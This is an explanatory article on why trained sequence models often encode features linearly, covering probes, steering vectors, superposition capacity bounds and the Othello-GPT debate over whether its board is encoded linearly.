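# Why trained sequence models encode features linearly, and how to tell a linear from a nonlinear encoding of a world model

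## What does it mean to represent something linearly?

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a sequence, such as a text or a list of moves in a board game. A program first splits the sequence into tokens, which are small units such as words, pieces of words, or single moves. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The training data has no labels for which language a text is in or where the pieces are on the board. Researchers still find such properties inside trained models, and they can often recover them with a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally store the properties they track in roughly this way.

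### From token to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path of a token through one as follows. The token first selects its embedding, a learned vector with hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix (apart from a rescaling step), and both write by adding a vector back. After layer ℓ the stream at a given token is therefore a plain sum:

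h = token embedding + outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to layer ℓ

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at a given layer and position. A transformer converts its last-layer activation h into a prediction using the unembedding, a matrix with one vector u_y for each token y in the vocabulary. The score of y is the dot product h·u_y, and the model's probability for y is proportional to exp(h·u_y).

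### Four claims that share a word

A feature is a property of the input, or of the world it describes, that an activation may encode. For example, a feature might be that the text is French, that its subject is a woman, or that a square on the board is empty. Saying that a network represents a feature linearly can mean at least four things.

In the oldest sense, a model represents a feature linearly if pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature have vectors that differ by roughly the same offset. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that in an early neural language model, the word vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", and it represents the change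 of gender.

A linear readout of an activation h is a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, w·h + b. If some choice of w and b gives positive values for French text and negative values for English, the language of the text is linearly readable. Researchers call the readout a linear probe when they fit w and b to labelled examples. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of sum.

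The third claim is that the whole activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each feature has a fixed vector W and each x is how strongly that feature is present. They stress that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Recognising irony, for example, may take many layers, and only the last step, from feature values to the activation, has to be linear. If the vectors overlap slightly, the sum can also hold more features than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition.

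Steering means adding a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs. If adding it makes the model continue in French instead of English and changes nothing else, then the vector represents the language for the purpose of control.

How closely these claims are connected depends partly on the layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proved links between offsets, readouts and steering for the final activation. The link from offsets to readouts can be derived in one line. Because the probability of a word y is proportional to exp(h·u_y), the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" equals h·(u_queen − u_king). If the difference between the two unembedding vectors points the same way for every such pair of words, one direction can be used to read off grammatical gender for all of them. The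 proof relies on the unembedding, so it doesn't apply directly to a middle layer, which has no unembedding immediately after it.

### An example in two dimensions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses two example features, whether a text is about cats and whether it is happy. We can illustrate the differences by giving these features invented numbers. Let the activation have two coordinates, (x, y), where "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1).

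| Text | Activation (x, y) | Cat readout: x − y | Happy readout: y |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| happy only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both features have a constant offset, both enter as terms of a sum, and a linear readout recovers each without error. But the probe weights for "cat" are (1, −1), while the vector that adds "cat" to a representation is (1, 0). Steering with the probe weights moves the happy text from (1, 1) to (2, 0), where the cat readout is 2 instead of 1 and the happy readout has dropped from 1 to 0. Adding (1, 0) moves it to (2, 1), where both readouts are correctly 1.

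Now suppose the same plane carries a third feature, whether the text is a question, with the vector (1, ½). The activation is still an exact sum, and steering works too, because adding (1, ½) to the activation of any statement produces exactly the activation of the corresponding question. Yet no linear readout detects questions. A text with only this feature sits at (1, ½), halfway between the cat text and the happy text, so any weighted sum plus a constant gives it the average of their two scores, which can never be higher than both. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network trained for the same job, can easily learn the rule that a text is a question exactly when y is a whole number plus ½.

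The trouble arises because three features share two dimensions, and Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions are needed to avoid it in general. If at most k features are present at once, the number of dimensions must grow roughly in proportion to k when any decoder is allowed, and roughly with the square of k when the decoder must be linear. An activation can therefore be a sum of feature vectors and still have too few dimensions for a linear decoder to recover the features.

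In real models, the best direction for reading a feature often differs from the best one for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied two features, truthfulness and sentiment, in three current open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested directions ranging from the mean difference, which is the average activation of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones, to the same vector corrected for how activations vary within each class. They set the strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Probing worked best nearer the corrected end and steering nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and feature. The cat example shows why a correction helps a probe. Texts vary in happiness along (1, 1), and removing that part from the offset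 (1, 0) leaves (½, −½), which is the cat readout up to scale. The probe needs this correction to ignore happiness, but a steering vector has a different requirement, which is to leave happiness unchanged. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further and argue that the two vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates.

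### Directions, subspaces and use

A linear representation can have more than one dimension. A feature may need a flat subspace, such as a plane, rather than a single direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with the "linear subspace hypothesis", which holds that all the information about a concept, such as grammatical number, lies in one such subspace. This is weaker than the claim that the concept lies along a single direction, because it allows more dimensions. It is also stronger than the claim that a probe can recover the concept, because it implies that erasing the subspace erases the concept.

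The early definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine linearly, as Chris Olah, one of its co-authors, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah's revised definition drops the requirement of a single dimension and keeps two conditions: features that occur together add, and a more intense instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week are arranged in a circle. These can still count as linear under Olah's definition, because the circle lies in a plane and each day has its own direction from the centre. Olah's definition seems right for most purposes, because interpretability methods can adapt to features with several dimensions fairly easily, whereas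 a failure of addition would undermine most of them.

A model may not use a feature that is linearly readable from its activations. If every later layer read only x − y, happiness would still be readable from y in the table's four texts, but it would have no influence on the output, and adding (1, 1) to the activation would change nothing. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish formation (does the input leave a linearly readable trace?) from use (does the output depend on that trace?), and complain that the literature often conflates them. A probe tests only formation. To test use, researchers need to intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on tool-calling agents in which a probe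 scored 99% (chance is 50%) while the model still failed to act.

### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is older than word vectors. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trace it to Smolensky in 1986 in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The king and queen result made the idea famous, and perhaps made it seem better supported than it was. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the items on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger, more varied one. Whether an offset is constant depends a good deal on which relations are tested.

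Word vectors of that period were also simpler than a transformer's activations. Each word had one vector, whatever the sentence around it. In a transformer, the activation at a word depends on everything before it, so it can carry features that belong to no single word, such as the mood of a review or the position in a game. Researchers largely kept the linear vocabulary when they studied activations. They trained linear probes on the inner layers of vision networks from 2016 and later on language models. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* stated the hypothesis in the form most people now know, that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, became a much-cited case in its favour a year later, although its encoding of the board state had at first looked nonlinear. Lee and colleagues counted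 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of this literature assumes the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify linear probes, steering vectors and similar tools.

Their exact assumption is often unclear, because the 2022 sentence has no quantifier such as "all" or "some". Smith (2024), in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a strong form, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and points out that finding more linear features adds little support for the strong form, since researchers who look with linear tools will find the linear cases. A network may also have knowledge that no feature represents. For example, a network that plays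 chess needs to follow the rule for how a knight moves, but that rule may exist only in how its circuits behave.

Neither form works well as a hypothesis. Taken literally, the strong form fails if there is a single counterexample, and Csordás and colleagues found one in small recurrent networks that mark a token's position in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. Lee and colleagues observe that defenders of the weak form can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some", and they propose stating the claim for one feature, model, layer and data set at a time. The open question is how much of what a model tracks is encoded linearly, and which parts.

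It is odd that so much of the representation is linear, because layers apply nonlinear functions between reading from the residual stream and writing back to it, and a stack of them can compute very complicated functions of its input. Training maximises the probability of the correct next token, and as Park and colleagues note, that objective depends on the representations only through the output probabilities. It has no term that favours constant offsets or features that a weighted sum can recover. The unembedding does impose some linearity at the very end, because the final scores are weighted sums of the last activation, but it does not constrain earlier layers in this way. A network could encode a feature nonlinearly in one layer and convert it to a linear code a few layers later, with the same predictions and the same loss. Yet Lee and colleagues report that studies most consistently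 find the clearest linear probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and they conclude in their survey that the field still cannot explain why a given feature is linear in one model or layer and not in another.

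## Is Othello-GPT's board encoded linearly?

Othello-GPT is convenient for studying linear encoding because a short program can work out the correct board after every move, and researchers can compare that board with what they read from the activations. Two studies of the same trained network reached opposite answers because they labelled the discs differently. The first concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly, while the second read the board with a linear probe that was right on more than 99% of squares.

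### The game and the network

Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no such move passes. One move can flip discs far from the new one, and a disc can flip many times in a game. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but finding the colours requires replaying the game.

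Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on such lists. It has 60 move tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The training data was 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Because the moves were random, it had to learn which moves are legal but not which are good, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

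On unseen games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%, so memorised sequences cannot explain the performance.

### The first answer: nonlinear

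Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the seventh layer. Because a powerful probe could in principle work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, the untrained network is a useful control here too. The nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 25.4% of its squares, so training had evidently made the board easier for them to decode.

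The linear probes recovered very little about disc colour. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. About 47% of squares in the data are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-scored probes of this kind and likewise found no gain over a baseline that used only the placement of discs.

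To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They picked one square, chose a new state for it, and used gradient descent to adjust the activation until the nonlinear probe reported the new board. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth to the last, then compared the network's top N moves with the N moves that were legal on the edited board. Each missing legal move and each included illegal move counted as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

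Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was reasonable, since only the nonlinear probe could read the board, and edits based on it changed the network's predictions in the right way. But the network might instead encode some simpler features linearly, with the probe's hidden layer computing the colours from them. According to Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Chris Olah had predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the first study, who expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

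### The second answer: linear in other variables

Nanda found the clue in a single neuron. It was active on black's turn if square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turn if the colors were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. If the next square beyond D1 on that diagonal is empty, the player can move there and trap the disc on D1, so the neuron detects one way for a move to be legal.

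In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg therefore replaced the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player to move. They used the weights Li and colleagues had released. The results below are percentages of squares predicted correctly.

| Layer, as published | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
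|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Each figure in the last column probably belongs one row lower. In the other two columns, layer 0 seems to be the residual stream before any layer has acted, when the activation holds only the latest move and its position in the game. No probe could read 90.9% of the board from that, as the last column shows for layer 0, and Nanda and colleagues report that their probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time at this point. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and obtained almost the same eight numbers for layers 1 to 8. Moving the column down one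 row doesn't change the conclusion, because the linear probe with the new labels still beats the nonlinear probe with the old ones at every layer.

### Why the labels matter

The two sets of labels describe the same board, and the relation between them shows why only one suits a linear probe. For an occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then c = r·p.

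| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (r) | Colour (c = r·p) |
|---|---|---|
| black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose an activation encodes r and p linearly, and a probe reads the colour with a weighted sum a·r + b·p + k. The two black rows get the scores a + b + k and −a − b + k, and the two white rows get −a + b + k and a − b + k. Each pair adds up to 2k. If both black scores were higher than both white scores, or both lower, the totals would differ, so no choice of weights can separate the colours. When the four cases are equally common, neither r nor p is correlated with c, and standard fitting methods set both weights to zero. The probe then does no better than chance at telling the colours apart, which is close to how Li and colleagues' linear probes performed.

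The argument only rules out reading the colour linearly from r and p. A network could still compute their product and store it along a separate direction, where a linear probe would find it. Linear probes do poorly with black and white labels, which is evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't do this much.

On black's turns p is always +1, so the colour equals r, and on white's turns it equals −r. A linear probe trained on only one player's turns should therefore be able to predict black and white labels, and the two players' probes should have opposite weights. Nanda tested this on the activations after layer 6, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game, where the activations behave oddly. Each probe was nearly perfect, and the two were nearly negations of each other. With its output flipped, the probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns, though less accurately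 in the corners. A probe trained on all turns has to use one set of weights for both players, and the weights that work for one cancel those that work for the other.

A nonlinear probe can easily compute the product. If r is 0 for an empty square, then c = |r + p| − 1 is +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Li and colleagues used hidden units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these can compute an absolute value, so the probe needs only two per square. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned a combination of this kind.

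In Othello-GPT, a disc's ownership relative to the player to move is therefore linearly readable, but its absolute colour is not, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The task requires only relative ownership, because swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

### Editing the board with one vector

Nanda and colleagues repeated the first study's intervention with a much simpler edit. They took the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square and added it to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors in the predicted moves was as follows:

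| Edit | Changing a disc's owner | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The simple edit works at least as well as the complicated one, but Nanda and colleagues had to apply it at multiple layers before the model's predictions matched the edited board. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may partly undo the edit.

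The formula c = r·p may also explain why the first study's edits worked although they relied on a nonlinear probe. Gradient descent can change the colour of one square by changing either r for that square or p. Changing p would reverse the colour of every other disc, which the procedure penalised because the target board differed in only one square. Changing r therefore incurred the smallest penalty, and adding the linear direction does roughly the same thing. If so, the success of those edits was good evidence that the network uses the board, but weak evidence that the encoding was nonlinear.

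The network starts computing the board in its first layer, where attention heads collect which squares have been played. After that layer, a linear probe can distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits an encoding of discs as mine or yours. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped its disc. Subtracting that direction reduced the errors, measured against the edited board, from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this feature too, though the edit was less complete than adding the mine or yours direction.

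### Late in the game

Nanda and colleagues tested the obvious account that Othello-GPT computes the board first and then the legal moves. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the unembedding, applied directly to that layer's activation, ranked the legal moves highest. In the first half of the game, the results mostly fit that order. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

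One possible reason is that late positions are easier. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours might be enough. But the network still uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, about as much as over the whole game. They suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that its early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board, but their results don't show which is right.

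The board probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. Perhaps the network needs the full board less then, or perhaps it fails to compute the board and uses something else instead. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is consistent with a failure to compute the board, but they did not test whether errors in the board cause the illegal predictions.

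### Smaller networks and other architectures

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 8 layers and with 1 or 8 attention heads. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, made legal predictions about 95% of the time. The probe accuracy at a given layer hardly depended on how many layers followed it, so the first layer of a one-layer network encoded the board about as well as the first layer of an 8-layer one. However, editing the linearly encoded board did not change the predictions accordingly in the one-layer networks, whereas it did in a network with four layers and one head. A linear probe alone would therefore have been misleading about the one-layer networks, because it can decode the board from them even though they apparently don't use it to make predictions.

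Edits to the last two layers of the 8-layer network also had no effect on the predicted moves, although probe accuracy there was at or near its peak of 99.5%. Hazineh and colleagues infer that the network completes the board in its middle layers and uses it there. A board in the last layer would be of little use because only the unembedding comes after it. The unembedding takes weighted sums, and whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares that a weighted sum can't detect.

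Other replications support the basic finding less directly. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, retrained an 8-layer model and again found that linear probe accuracy rose with depth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic data, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also linearly mapped one model's final-layer features onto another's. For synthetic games, the mapped features had cosine similarities of roughly 0.73 to 0.97 with the other model's features (1 would be a perfect match). They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It is weak evidence that the board is encoded linearly, however, because they did not probe for mine and yours.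 The compared models had also been trained on only 20,000 games each, and still predicted illegal moves in 24% to 38% of synthetic positions.

The training data seems to matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 100,000 championship games. It predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes of it got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues cite later work by Vafa and colleagues in which a championship-trained network accepted a next move after one sequence of moves but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The linear result comes from the network trained on random games, so it may not hold for every network that predicts Othello moves well.

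The linear directions for different squares share the same few components for mine, yours and empty. With 64 squares and three possible states there are 192 directions, and a standard probe learns each one separately. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them to build all 192 directions. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% as many parameters, and its state vectors needed only two dimensions. Each readout is still a weighted sum of the activation, so the board is still encoded linearly.

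### A board computed from many local rules

Othello-GPT has to compute the boards for all moves in parallel, from information that is only partly processed. It can't work through a whole game by updating the board after each move, as a programmer would, because each layer of a transformer can only use what earlier layers have produced. If the network completes the board for move 19 in layer 5, it can't use that board to compute the one for move 20 until layer 6. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and games last up to 60 moves.

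Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. In one such rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The label is relative to the player who moves next, so "yours" means owned by the player who has just moved. The rule is often right, because a move to A4 often captures along that row, but it also applies in some positions where it shouldn't. Later layers correct the affected squares. This would explain why the probes gradually become more accurate from layer to layer.

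The model seems to use similar rules to get from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of them, they found neurons in the middle layers that almost perfectly detect the pattern or a small group of patterns for the same move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, with the latest move and the state of every square (mine, yours or empty) as inputs. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the corresponding move on squares outside the middle of the board. It fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the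 move legal, and in 0.8% where a different pattern did.

These neurons are clearly involved, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute. The evidence on how the network computes ownership is also mixed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes attention layers that copy each square's ownership from earlier moves. It also reports a failed attempt to use simple rules to explain how the feed-forward layers determine which discs a move turns over. Its author considers this only mild evidence against the local-rules account because the attempt tested one specific set of rules.

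## What does a network gain from linear encodings?

Othello-GPT could have stored each disc's owner in any code its later layers could decode, and its predictions could have been just as good. Many explanations of why it learned a linear code are based on the code's usefulness. Later layers can decode a linear code with little computation, and a linear readout that works on familiar inputs may be more likely than a nonlinear one to work on new inputs. But linear decoding requires more dimensions than other methods, and the usefulness of a code doesn't explain how training finds it.

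### Reading in one step

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to encode features linearly. First, every attention head and every neuron begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so any of them can read a linearly encoded feature directly. Second, simple computations produce linear encodings. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so its output already measures a feature along one direction. Third, linear encodings are statistically efficient. If French has its own direction, what a network learns from French texts about football also applies to French texts about cooking. A network with a separate code for every combination of language and topic would have to learn each combination separately.

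Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest, in a single sentence, that a matrix multiplication lets each neuron use its own subset of linear features, and they leave a complete explanation to future work. This is useful in Othello because a disc can belong to many of the patterns that make a move legal, and each neuron that detects a pattern needs a different group of squares. With a linear code, a neuron can select those squares through its weights alone.

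A nonlinear code would require more computation than a linear one, but perhaps not much more. Suppose Othello-GPT needed the absolute colour of every disc but stored only each disc's owner and the player to move. Two hidden units per square can compute the colour, so 128 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, about 6%, could decode the whole board and write the colours back to the residual stream along separate directions. This would delay the colours by one layer, and every later layer could then read them linearly. Elhage and colleagues think nonlinear codes are generally inefficient, but they call this an intuition and accept that a network can use such codes if it devotes several layers to them.

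A neuron also adds a constant to its weighted sum and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues prove that these steps don't extend what the neuron can read, as long as the function always rises with its input. If the neuron's output separates texts that have a feature from texts that lack it, the weighted sum already separates them. A single neuron can therefore read a yes-or-no feature exactly when the feature is linearly readable.

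This argument shows that linear encodings have a benefit, but gives no reason to think that training will produce them. If later layers have already learned to decode a nonlinear code, replacing it with a linear one may not reduce the loss. The argument also doesn't cover a feature that only one feed-forward block reads. Such a block has a hidden layer, like a nonlinear probe, so it can decode a nonlinear code by itself.

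If networks encoded features linearly only because linear encodings are easy to read, we would expect features that many components read to be linear, while features read by a single nonlinear component could take any form. Othello-GPT fits this expectation, since many neurons depend on whether a disc belongs to the player to move, and the task never requires the disc's absolute colour. But one network is only a weak test, and several other explanations predict the same result.

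### What linear reading costs

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. Each network multiplied the feature values by a matrix, multiplied the result by the matrix's transpose, added a constant and set negative results to zero. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks that didn't set negative results to zero never stored more than two.

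Superposition works only if features rarely occur together, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, its own readout is 1 and those of its neighbours are 0.31, which a negative constant can remove. But when two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 0.62.

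Garg and colleagues work out the general cost. Let m be the number of stored features and k the largest number present at once. Feature j has the vector a_j and a strength z_j of at most 1, and b_i holds the weights that read feature i, scaled so that b_i·a_i = 1. The readout of feature i from an activation h is then

b_i·h = z_i + Σ z_j (b_i·a_j), summed over the other features present

The sum is interference, and it can't exceed kμ if none of the products b_i·a_j is larger than μ. The error therefore stays within a tolerance ε when μ = ε/k. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have dot products of roughly 1/√d, and keeping the product of every pair among m vectors below μ takes about 4·ln m/μ² dimensions. Substituting ε/k for μ gives 4k²·ln m/ε² dimensions. The factor is k² because the interference terms might all have the same sign.

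They also prove that no choice of vectors and weights can do much better. Reading every combination linearly takes at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, while an unrestricted decoder needs only on the order of k·log(m/k).

These guarantees hold for every set of k features, including the one with the largest total interference. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers typical sets instead. If the directions are random, the interference terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times the size of one, instead of k times. The requirement then falls to 2k·ln(2m/δ)/ε² dimensions, where δ is the probability that any readout is wrong by more than ε.

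For example, suppose a model stores a million features, 20 are present at a time, and errors must stay below ½, which is enough to tell a present feature (1) from an absent one (0).

| Requirement | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Any decoder, every combination | k·ln(m/k), times an unstated constant | about 220, times that constant |
| Linear readouts, every combination | 4k²·ln m/ε² | about 88,000 |
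| Linear readouts, failing for at most 1% of combinations on average | 2k·ln(2m/δ)/ε² | about 3,100 |

A width of about 3,100 dimensions is ordinary for a language model, but 88,000 would be far wider than usual. Storing two million features instead of one million would raise the 88,000 figure by only 5%, while having 40 features present at once instead of 20 would quadruple it and double the 3,100 figure. The required width therefore depends much more on the number of features present at once than on the total number stored.

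Vompa's result depends on the features having independent, random directions and strengths unrelated to those directions. It held up well in simulations that met these assumptions, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. Trained networks don't meet them exactly, because features that often occur together, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This overlap helps a readout when both features are present, but it could cause errors in a text about Christmas in July. The guarantee, which covers typical combinations of features, may therefore be least reliable for unusual ones.

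A network short of dimensions could also gain from reading features nonlinearly. One method finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its vector from the activation, and repeats the process on what is left. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) recommends related methods for recovering overlapping features. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle carry out such procedures too, so language models could store features more densely than linear readouts can retrieve. Linear probes would miss those features, and so would standard sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features. The capacity results don't settle whether trained models store features this way.

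The next layer also doesn't need to read every feature. Garg and colleagues note that a layer computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, so it can't extract a million features one by one. Reading a linear feature takes little computation, which is a reason to make features linear for the parts of the network that read them. This is a weaker requirement than making every stored feature linearly readable at every layer.

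### Recognising new combinations

The argument from statistical efficiency also has a more formal version. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study networks that turn an image into a vector, from which linear readouts identify concepts such as the object or its colour. Training images contain few of the possible combinations. Photographs of a cat on a person are common, for example, and photographs of a person on a cat are rare. Uselis and colleagues work out what the vectors must be like if the readouts are to succeed on all combinations. They set three conditions:

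- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, there are vectors that the readouts classify as that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any acceptable subset of the combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different acceptable subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

An acceptable subset contains either just over half of the combinations, or one combination plus one variant of it for each concept. For concepts with two values, Uselis and colleagues prove that, under the conditions, the vector must be a sum with one part for each concept, and changing one concept must move the vector in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the movement for any other concept.

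The proof relies on how gradient descent trains a linear classifier. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, training converges on the boundary with the widest margin between them. If all acceptable subsets have to produce the same boundary, every example must lie at the edge of the margin. All images with a cat therefore get the same cat score, whatever else they contain. This means adding a cat always shifts the vector by the same amount, so the vector is a sum. The widest-margin readout for cats points along this shift. Changing any other concept leaves the cat score unchanged, so the shift for that concept must be at right angles to the one for cats.

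The earlier example of cat and happy texts shows why a linear code isn't enough for a readout to classify kinds of text missing from training. In that example, "cat" added (1, 0) and "happy" added (1, 1), and the readout x − y detects cats perfectly. But suppose the training data lacks texts that are happy but not about cats. The widest-margin boundary for cats is then x = ½, which puts such a text, at (1, 1), on the cat side. If "happy" added (0, 1) instead, training would find x = ½ whichever of the four texts was missing, and the readout would classify the missing text correctly.

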